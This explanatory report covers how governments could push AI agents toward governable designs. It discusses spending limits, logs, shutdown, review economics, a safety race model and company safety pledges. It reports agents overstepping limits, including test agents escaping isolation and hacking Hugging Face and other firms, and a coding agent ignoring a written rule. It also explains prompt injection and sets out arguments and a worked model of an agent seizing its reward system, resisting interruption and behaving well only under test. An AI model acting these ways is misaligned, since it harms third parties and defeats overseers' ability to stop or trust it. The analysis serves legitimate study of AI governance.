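# Government policy for steering AI agents toward governable designs under commercial pressure

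## What makes an AI agent easier or harder to govern

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on the world, with limited human involvement. For example, an agent can book a flight, while a chatbot can answer a question about flights. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. Operator ordered groceries and made restaurant reservations by typing and clicking in a web browser. Companies now sell agents that write software, shop online and do office work.

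An agent's architecture, meaning how it is built, affects how much control people keep over it. A governable design lets people see what an agent is doing, limit it, stop it, and trace its actions to someone responsible. Governments can encourage such designs through bans, required features, audits, liability rules, public money and agreements with other countries. Developers, meanwhile, compete to sell agents that do more with less supervision.

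### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, a model only answers prompts. Developers turn it into an agent by putting it in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes a next step, such as a search of a supplier's catalogue. The software carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which then writes another step. The loop continues until the job is finished or something stops it.

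*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) sorts the resources around the model into planning, memory and tool use. Planning breaks a large task into smaller ones. Memory stores facts about earlier work outside the model, where the agent can retrieve them. Tools are connections to other software, such as a search engine, a company database or a payment service. Many tools require credentials, which are passwords or digital keys that prove the holder is authorized. An agent that has its user's credentials can complete a purchase as well as recommend one.

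Whether a system counts as an agent depends more on whether it runs in a loop with access to tools than on how advanced its model is. Osmond and Jego (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency in this sense, while a smaller, older model running in a loop with permission to change a database has considerable agency. Some researchers propose AI that only answers questions as an alternative to agents. Such a system can still give bad advice, but the advice has no effect until a person acts on it.

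### Three layers of architecture

A hypothetical group of clinics wants an agent to keep its supplies in stock. Its engineers could build the agent in two ways using the same language model.

| Layer | Narrow build | Broad build |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its training | A general-purpose language model | The same model |
| Software around the model | One ordering tool for one supplier's catalogue; a $5,000 limit per order, above which a purchasing officer must approve; orders stay in draft until 5 p.m.; no memory between jobs; a log of reasoning and actions | Browser, email and payment tools; no limit and no approvals; memory that persists between jobs and that nobody reviews; no log beyond the supplier's confirmation emails |
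| Infrastructure it runs on | An isolated machine that can reach only the supplier's site; a credential of the agent's own, which the clinics can revoke | An office computer with open internet access; the purchasing manager's own login and the company card |

Through the model and its training, the developer shapes the agent's tendencies, such as whether it asks before a sensitive step, refuses a harmful request, or writes out its reasoning in words that people can follow. Training can make a model more likely to question an unusual quantity, but it can't guarantee that the model will do so every time.

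The company that builds the agent, and in part the business that deploys it, designs the software around the model, often called scaffolding. They choose the tools, memory, approval steps and standing instructions. A $5,000 spending limit, for example, can be written into the prompt or built into the ordering tool. In the prompt, the limit is more text for the model to process, and the model may fail to follow it. A limit inside the tool is ordinary code that rejects an out-of-bounds request whatever the model produced. Safin and Balta (2026) call this tool fencing in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*.

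Infrastructure covers the computers and networks that an agent runs on, and the systems that issue its credentials and carry its payments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which make driving safer by changing the road rather than training the driver. People who had no part in building an agent can constrain it through infrastructure. For example, a cloud provider can switch off the machine it runs on, and a supplier can refuse orders from software that doesn't identify itself.

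In most deployments, no single company controls all of these factors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the practical work among model developers, agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms.

### One mistaken order, and six properties

The clinics need 400 boxes of gloves. The supplier sells gloves in cartons of ten boxes, at $80 a carton, so the right order is 40 cartons for $3,200. Both agents confuse boxes with cartons and try to buy 400 cartons for $32,000.

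The first difference is in scope and permissions. The narrow agent's ordering tool blocks the order because it exceeds a spending limit, and passes it to the purchasing officer. Whoever set the limit only had to decide how much the clinics could afford to lose on one order, and didn't have to foresee a mix-up between boxes and cartons. The broad agent charges $32,000 to the company card, and only the card's limit caps its spending. Security engineers call the narrow approach least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs.

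Narrow permissions also limit what an attacker can do with an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre issued jointly with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand, explains that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process. A hidden instruction on the supplier's site could make the narrow agent buy unwanted goods, $5,000 at a time. The same attack on the broad agent could let the attacker use its email and payment tools. CISA (2026) also lists privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than anyone intended to give it, among the risks of agents.

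Osmond and Jego overstate an agent's limits when they describe it as strictly bound by its prompt and tools. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 in which some 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. The case is extreme because OpenAI was testing hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Still, a written limit protects the clinics only if the software and the isolated machine enforce it.

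The purchasing officer receives a $32,000 request. Because the narrow build keeps readable reasoning, she can also see the steps that led to it: 400 were needed, the agent set the quantity to 400, and the price was per carton. She can spot the confusion, correct the order, and change the catalogue entry so that the error doesn't recur. Without those steps, she would have only the total and would have to work out whether it was wrong and why.

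This works only if the written steps reflect how the agent reached its action, which is part of what legible reasoning means. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, and they treat faithfulness as a condition of any benefit from displayed reasoning. They add that too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms the reader. The *Singapore Consensus* cites research by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which suggests that written reasoning does not always match what the model did. An officer can still learn from an error she finds in the steps, but the absence of errors is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than she might think.

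People who see many confirmation prompts start to click through them, which developers call approval fatigue. For example, a user might approve an agent's order without checking it because it is the fortieth request of the day.

Reversible actions give the clinics another chance to correct mistakes. The narrow agent's order stays in draft until 5 p.m., and until then anyone in the purchasing office can discard it at no cost. The broad agent's payment has already gone through, so the clinics can only ask for a refund. Safin and Balta call holding an action in draft "write staging". They treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it, since a manager's signature does not make a payment easier to recover. Where the supplier's system has no draft stage, the clinics' engineers can add one to their own system, though this causes some delay.

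The broad agent's memory makes the problem worse, because it has stored 400 cartons as the normal monthly quantity and the agent has set up a standing order with the supplier based on that figure. Feng and colleagues consider memory that users can inspect and edit a suitable target for regulation. This feature would let the clinics' staff correct the figure, but in this build nobody knows the figure is there.

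Reliable shutdown means that people can halt an agent at any point and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of halting it, so the control has to be outside the model's loop. Suppose a clinic notices a problem with its agent's glove orders. In the narrow build, the agent has its own credential, and once the officer revokes it, the supplier's system accepts no more orders from the agent. In the broad build, the agent shares the manager's login, so she cannot revoke its access without locking herself out. If she just closes the browser window, the standing order continues at the supplier, and the next scheduled session starts from the same faulty memory.

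According to Perez, agents in general are difficult to stop because halting an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. Besides a switch, a stop requires someone with the authority to use it and enough evidence to justify doing so, and even then people may not act. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them.

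Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents to find out how often anyone stops harmful AI systems. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop had been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while the gap for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because they rest on the models' judgements about what could have happened.

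Next the clinics want to know whether the agent made the same mistake with syringes. The narrow build's log records the inputs, tool calls, quantities and results, so the officer can check by searching for every order in which the agent treated a carton as a single item. With only the supplier's confirmation emails, she would have to compare deliveries with needs, product by product, and she still wouldn't know what information the agent had started from. The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes records, which let people reconstruct what an agent did, from legibility, which lets them understand it, though records and readable reasoning overlap. The log also needs protection, because someone could tamper with it and it may contain sensitive data.

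The last property is an identity that can be traced to a responsible party. The narrow agent's order includes the agent's identifier and proof that the purchasing office authorised it. A supplier who finds an order for 400 cartons odd can see that software placed it and knows whom to call. The broad agent used the manager's login, so the supplier's system records the order as hers, and she can't easily prove that she didn't place it.

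Governing an agent requires being able to find a person or company responsible for it, because the agent itself cannot be held legally responsible. Kolt quotes the leading American summary of agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Chan and colleagues describe identity binding as confirming who a person or company is, then linking that identity to the agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. The identity need not be public, and access to it could be limited to authorised parties. An identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a business can benefit from approval steps and undo functions even if nobody else adopts them.

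An agent does not need every property in full. Safin and Balta distinguish agency, what a system can perceive and affect, from autonomy, how much it does without human involvement, and they grade each on five levels to help designers. When people have fewer chances to correct an agent's errors, its agency has to be limited to what the model can handle reliably alone. The clinics could leave an agent unattended all year if it could only read stock levels and draft a shopping list. The broad build combines wide agency with almost no supervision, which Safin and Balta consider the most valuable combination in theory and the hardest to deploy.

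### Output rules, design rules and process rules

A legislature that wanted to deal with the $32,000 order could write three kinds of rule.

An output rule is a legal requirement about what an agent does or what harm it causes, whatever its design. For the purchasing agent, the rule might forbid committing the user to a purchase the user did not authorise, and require the company that supplied the agent to pay for any resulting loss. The broad build would comply as long as it made no such purchase, and the narrow build would break the rule if an unauthorised order got past its safeguards.

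A design rule is a legal requirement or prohibition about how an agent is built. For example, a rule could require any agent that can spend money to have a spending limit in code that the model cannot change. The broad build breaks this rule on the day the clinics install it, even if every order it places is correct. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains design rules for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires that these systems be able to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt them through a stop button or a similar procedure.

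A process rule legally requires the developer to assess and manage risk through a documented procedure, without prescribing a design or result. Here it might require the developer to list the ways the agent could place a wrong order, test for each, record what it did about them, and repeat the process after any major change. The developer of the broad build could comply and still sell the agent without a spending limit, as long as it had done the assessment and recorded its reasons.

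A small change in wording can turn an output rule into a design rule. "The agent must stop when its user orders it to" is an output rule, because compliance depends only on the agent's behaviour. "The agent must have a stop control that works independently of the model" is a design rule, although it doesn't specify how to build the control.

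## Why commercial competition favours agents that are harder to govern

A business buys an agent to get work done with less of its employees' time. If a purchasing officer has to check every order the agent drafts, the business still pays her for the checking. If the agent places orders by itself, she can do something else, and the developer can charge for more of the work she used to do. A safeguard that takes up an employee's time therefore makes the agent worth less to the buyer, even if it protects other people from the agent's mistakes, unless it also prevents mistakes that would cost the buyer more than that time.

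### Why tools become agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers build advanced AI as a tool. He gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, and that a system that only did the calculation would still be extremely useful.

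The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools would lose to agents for an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a job helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate the total time. If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed.

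As the software improves, human review takes up a larger share of the time needed for each task. Suppose an agent takes 30 seconds to do a task and its reviewer takes three minutes. Making the agent instantaneous would cut the total time by one seventh, while removing the reviewer would cut it by six sevenths.

Gwern adds that the reviewer may stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, the players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007 people were increasingly the cause of losses, sometimes because they clicked on the wrong square. Now the human players mostly prepare openings. Gwern sees something similar in the US military's drone programme, where a shortage of pilots and the pressure of operations gradually reduce human control towards a formality.

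His technical reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can always choose not to act, so in principle it never does worse than a tool. Choosing actions also helps it learn, because it can pick which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. A company that builds tools instead of agents would then fall behind in both what its product can do and how intelligent the product is.

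The economic half of the argument has held up. Companies that began with chatbots now sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of AI catastrophe, gives the same explanation, which is that building agents makes business sense because users want them.

The technical half of Gwern's argument explains why developers add agency, but not why they would leave out spending limits, drafts or logs. Most of his examples are internal choices, such as selecting training examples or deciding which part of an image to examine closely, and none of those requires a company card or an unattended browser. Much of the ability of current agents also comes from a language model that learned by predicting a fixed body of text, before anyone gave it tools. Trading firms, his own example, let software act without approval but tightly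 restrict what it may do. He also concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to remain.

### What an approval costs

A hypothetical medical supplier uses an agent to chase unpaid bills. For each overdue account, the agent reads the payment record, decides whether the person still owes money, and if so sends a demand and reports the debt to a credit agency. The supplier has 10,000 such accounts a month. The figures below are assumptions, in round numbers:

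- An employee costs $40 an hour, including benefits and overheads. Handling an account by hand takes 12 minutes, or $8, so the whole job costs $80,000 a month without an agent.
- The agent uses 20 cents of computing per account. Reviewing its decision takes an employee three minutes, or $2.
- The agent gets 1 percent of accounts wrong, and each error sends a demand to someone who owes nothing. A reviewer catches 70 percent of the errors in the accounts she sees.
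- Each wrong demand costs the supplier $100 in apologies and lost goodwill. It costs the recipient $600 in lost time and damaged credit.
- Software can pick out the riskiest 5 percent of accounts, which contain half of the errors.

| Per month | Review every account | Review the riskiest 5% | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | $20,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Computing | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
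| Wrong demands sent | 30 | 65 | 100 |
| Supplier's loss from wrong demands | $3,000 | $6,500 | $10,000 |
| Supplier's total cost | $25,000 | $9,500 | $12,000 |
| Recipients' loss | $18,000 | $39,000 | $60,000 |
| Total cost to everyone | $43,000 | $48,500 | $72,000 |

The supplier does best by reviewing 5 percent of accounts. Reviewing the rest would cost another $19,000 and stop 35 more wrong demands. That is about $543 per wrong demand stopped, but each one costs the supplier only $100. Including the recipients' losses, each wrong demand costs $700, so reviewing every account is cheapest overall.

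Even with full review, the agent costs the supplier far less than doing the job by hand, so a heavily supervised agent can be profitable. But it makes $15,500 a month less profit than a lightly supervised one, and a competitor that skips most of the reviews can pass some of that saving on to its customers. The table also leaves out delays, such as when an account that the agent finishes on Friday evening waits until Monday for review.

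Better models strengthen the case for dropping reviews. If the error rate fell from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, reviewing the riskiest accounts would save the supplier $700 a month but still cost $1,000, so the supplier would stop reviewing them. Twenty wrong demands would then go out each month, down from 65. But a supplier used to an agent that rarely errs may give it bigger jobs, in which one mistake does more damage.

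The calculation also suggests that competition gives businesses more reason to remove approval requirements than spending limits or logs. Each approval costs money. A spending limit or log costs something to build but almost nothing per transaction, so a business has little reason to remove it unless it blocks work the business wants done.

### Harm to people outside the sale

Economists call a cost that a transaction imposes on outsiders an externality. In the example, the arrangement the supplier prefers costs it $6,500 a month in errors and costs the recipients six times as much. The recipients had no say in how the agent worked and can't take their business elsewhere.

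The victims in most of the known incidents of 2026 were third parties, not customers who had chosen an agent and accepted its risks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several of these incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The same month, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse model hacked another company after a misconfigured test let it reach the internet. Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords. Google disclosed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

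These tests show who is harmed when an agent exceeds its limits, but not that customers' demand for autonomy caused the harm, since the agents were being tested for hacking ability, not sold. Google's delay also suggests that a developer may gain by keeping quiet about damage that nobody has traced to it.

The largest possible harms would exceed what a company could pay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His forecast is about more capable agents, and he grants that the actual incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. If he's right, the developer could lose no more than everything it owns, and other people would bear the rest of the damage.

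A safety failure at one developer can also harm the others. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company before it sells shares. In it, the company warned that a serious incident at any leading developer could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). A company that cuts a safeguard therefore keeps all the savings, while its rivals share any loss of trust. This is one reason for a company to want rules that bind its competitors, even if those rules are costly for it too.

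### What buyers ask for without any law

Buyers lose money when agents fail, and some are large enough to insist on better ones before they sign a contract. The investment-research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses accounted for 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and that more than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year. According to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, the reliability and security of AI platforms are under intense scrutiny, though this is an analyst firm's judgement, not a measure of what buyers pay for.

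Individual customers also reject unreliable products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is by a programmer who uses coding agents every day. He went back from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.5 because the newer model stopped following instructions within weeks. One of his agents twice published code to a shared repository, ignoring a rule he had written in capital letters. He concluded that agents can ignore written rules and that only checks in code are binding. By the same reasoning, a spending limit is more reliable inside the ordering tool than in the prompt.

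Of the six properties of a governable agent, buyers have the strongest reason to demand scope and permissions, because their own money and data are at stake. They also want records, because a business needs to reconstruct what its agent did to settle a dispute with a supplier or satisfy an accountant. But buyers have no reason to open those records to outsiders, and sometimes have good reason to keep them private.

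Reversible actions and shutdown are harder cases because the business using an agent doesn't bear all the harm when they are missing. A business will pay for drafts and undo buttons in its own systems, since it would otherwise have to correct the agent's mistakes itself. It gains much less from being able to withdraw a false debt report that has already damaged a stranger's credit. It also wants a switch that stops the agent from spending its money, but has less reason to want one that stops tasks the agent has left running on other companies' computers, because those tasks mostly affect those companies.

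Buyers like to see an agent's reasoning, but the developer decides how much of it to display. *Tech Trenches* reports that an AI director at the chipmaker AMD examined 6,852 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent and found that the median length of the visible reasoning had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 600. Customers can notice a drop like that and complain, but it's much harder for them to find out whether the remaining 600 characters reflect how the agent decided what to do.

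A traceable identity is the property that the market is least likely to supply in an agent. It mainly helps a supplier who receives a strange order or a stranger who receives a false demand, neither of whom pays for the agent. The first buyer to pay for one also gains very little until other companies recognise it.

### A model of the race

Developers face pressure from each other as well as from customers, because they are racing to build more capable systems. In this race, a safeguard slows a developer down as well as adding reviewers' wages. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of such a race.

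In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The larger μ is, the more the outcome depends on capability rather than on which teams skimp on precautions.

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

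Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing an equally careful rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(en),

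or at full safety when μ is at least en. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

If two firms with μ = 1 and e = 1 both choose full safety, each wins half the time and always succeeds when it wins, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If one firm cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other firm has the same reason to cut, and both continue until s = 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but half of the wins are disasters, so its expected payoff is only 0.25. Both firms would do better if they returned to full safety together, but neither gains by changing its safety level alone. A further cut to 0.4 would reduce a firm's expected payoff to 0.238, and a lone return to full safety would reduce it to 0.125.

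Enmity, the number of firms and what they know all change the result. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

| | No firm knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two firms, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five firms, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five firms, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

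Information raises the danger because a firm that learns it is weak cuts its safety to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest firm always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can maintain. Its safety level is its lead over the second firm divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and disaster follows four times out of five.

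Adding firms usually makes things worse, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when each firm knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak firms cut corners, and when many firms compete, the winner is rarely a weak one.

The dangerous information in the model concerns capabilities, which companies already publish as benchmark scores, so this is not a case against transparency in general. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also undermine the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement.

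### Where the model fits agent developers badly

The race in the model happens once and has one winner, whereas agent developers release new models every few months and nobody leads for long. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* describes a market in which freely downloadable models trail the best private ones by about four months. Losing one round of such a race does less harm to a developer than losing the only round, which corresponds to a lower e and a safer equilibrium. But more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that misses a release soon has little new to sell, so the pressure returns with every round.

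In the model, safety only slows a team down. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* objects that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be effective. This is true of agents, since a purchasing agent that buys ten times too many gloves is both dangerous and a poor product. The model therefore applies best to precautions customers wouldn't pay for, such as protecting strangers from an agent's mistakes.

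The model also oversimplifies failure by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster and that a disaster ends everything. Four developers had hacking incidents in 2026 although none of them had won, and the incidents were small enough for the companies to learn from. Having more developers therefore creates more possible sources of harm than the model includes, but also more warnings.

The same commenter suggests adding a regulator to the two-firm example. If a law required both firms to maintain a safety level of at least 0.8, each would still win half the time, but the chance of disaster would fall from 50 percent to 20 percent, and each firm's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.4. Firms in such a race could therefore sincerely want a law that prevents them from choosing the lower safety levels they otherwise would.

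Armstrong and colleagues have the firms choose at the same time, so neither can commit first. Suppose instead that one of the two firms promises to keep its safety at 0.8. If the other doesn't believe the promise and stays at 0.5, the careful firm wins only about a quarter of the time, its expected payoff falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is still 43 percent. If the other firm does believe it, that firm no longer needs to take such large risks to stay ahead, and its best reply is to raise its own safety to about 0.69. The chance of disaster then falls to 27 percent, and the careful firm's expected payoff rises to 0.31, which is higher than before the promise. In this version of the race, a firm can benefit from restraint if its rival can tell that the restraint is real.

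Amodei believes that restraint also spreads in practice, through what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He also admits that a company has more influence when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, who follows the industry closely, objects that Anthropic makes others race towards more powerful AI as well as better practices, and that even its best practices are far from good enough.

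### What the companies have done

Anthropic's safety pledges have mostly weakened, as the race model would predict. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to hold models back until it had safeguards to match their dangers. It then loosened the policy in steps. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a model under its third level of protection without first fully defining the fourth, which it had once promised to do. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that promise, and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger level four. In the original policy, Anthropic had also promised detailed warning tests.

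*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, reports that on February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and some outside review, in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The essay pairs each loosening with a higher valuation, but Anthropic's valuation was climbing throughout this period, so almost any policy change would have coincided with a higher one. It is more telling that Anthropic still undertakes to delay when it can't show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only until it has used up its lead over competitors. This is close to the model's public-information case, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose.

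In June Anthropic said it wouldn't pause development alone, because a pause by one developer would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation it thought was needed (Quartz, 2026). It wanted several well-resourced developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its stock-market listing only days earlier.

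Companies have nevertheless held back products that they could have sold. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release in the spring, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Nolan (2026) thought the decision could benefit Anthropic in the long run (*What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). OpenAI paused some training of its newest models in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, and again in September. It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, KTVU reports.

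OpenAI lost time against its rivals by showing restraint, so the simplest version of the race model, in which developers cut safety whenever that helps them win, can't fully explain its behaviour. But OpenAI may not have acted against its commercial interest. An agent that exceeds its authority is hard to sell to businesses, and OpenAI had just had the most public incident in the industry. The case fits well with the idea that companies take care when their own customers and reputation are at stake.

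Anthropic says its most recent delay had no such trigger. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because a few months often separate the leading American developers. The delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

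Anthropic added a second restriction, the 14-day rule. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Amodei also asked Congress to impose a longer wait on every leading developer.

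Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that don't adopt similar ones, as Yeni Safak reports. It had also committed to spend at least $417 billion on renting chips and servers, however its business performs. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic wanted investors to fund a race towards greater autonomy, even though it admitted that safety might not keep up.

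Anthropic's legal structure protects it from some commercial pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also gives the founders' company 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't easily vote for a faster schedule. But the founders still have to win customers and pay for computers.

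None of these decisions made the agents on sale easier to govern. A training delay doesn't change the permissions, approvals or logs of a customer's agent. It may give Anthropic time to build a better-behaved model, but a business can still deploy that model with a shared password and no spending limit.

*Tech Trenches* raises the more basic objection that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including two new models on November 9, ten days before its shares started trading. The share price rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. An index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay, though it suggests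 that investors weren't alarmed.

The main limit to this objection, which *Tech Trenches* concedes, is that Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would expose it to legal action. *Tech Trenches* therefore accepts that Anthropic did delay some training. There is less reason to trust the 14-day rule, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety research, and it hasn't said that anyone will log which projects use the new model.

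Amodei agrees that large technology companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves completely. He proposes verification by embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to an employee's. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. But *Tech Trenches* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and thezvi writes that developers have not given evaluators everything that employee-like access would imply. In the two-firm race, the careful firm's expected payoff falls by a fifth if it makes a promise its rival can't check, but rises if the rival believes the promise. An evaluator who could confirm when training started, and which projects had used the new model in its first two weeks, would give OpenAI and Google much more reason to slow down as well.

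## The case for regulating how agents are built

The case for regulating design is strongest for agents whose worst behaviour might appear only once, when it is too late to correct. For mistakes that are frequent, limited and easy to trace, lawmakers could instead respond to this commercial pressure by holding companies responsible for what their agents do. If a law made the medical supplier pay the $600 that each wrong demand costs its recipient, reviewing every account would become its cheapest option, and nobody would need to tell it how to build the agent.

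Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, conclude in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. These agents choose between plans according to how well each should serve a goal over a long period. They argue that such an agent gains from stopping people who might interfere with it, and that a capable one can behave well whenever it is being tested, so passing a test can't show that it is safe.

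### Why an agent might resist control

The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training adjusts it toward those that earn a high score, called reward. Developers want reward to track useful work, but it depends on a physical process, such as a person pressing a button or a program checking an answer. An agent can raise its reward by doing the work or by interfering with that process.

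Cohen worked out when interference would be the better choice in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. He explained its assumptions on a podcast of the Center for AI Policy:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It acts rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
- It doesn't rule out in advance that tampering with its reward signal would bring high reward.
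- Experimenting with that signal isn't extremely costly.
- Some course of action open to the agent would let it take over the infrastructure people use to control it.

An agent that met all five conditions would probably take control of its own reward. Its main remaining incentive would be to keep anyone from interrupting that control. The chance of interruption would never fall to zero, so the agent could always use more energy and resources to reduce it. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

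A hypothetical agent shows why the length of the period matters. If it does its job, its overseers award it 0.8 points a day on average. If it tries to seize the scoring system, it earns nothing for five days. With probability q, it then succeeds and gets 1 point a day for the rest of the period. Otherwise, its operators shut it down and it gets nothing more. Over N days, the agent can expect 0.8N points from doing its job and q(N − 5) points from the attempt.

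At q = 0.9, the attempt brings more points than the job only if N is more than 45. Over ten days, the job brings 8 points and the attempt 4.5, but over a year the job brings 292 and the attempt 324. If q is 0.8 or less, the job always brings at least as many points as the attempt. A weak agent with this design would therefore do its job, and its good behaviour would be little evidence of how a stronger agent with the same design would behave.

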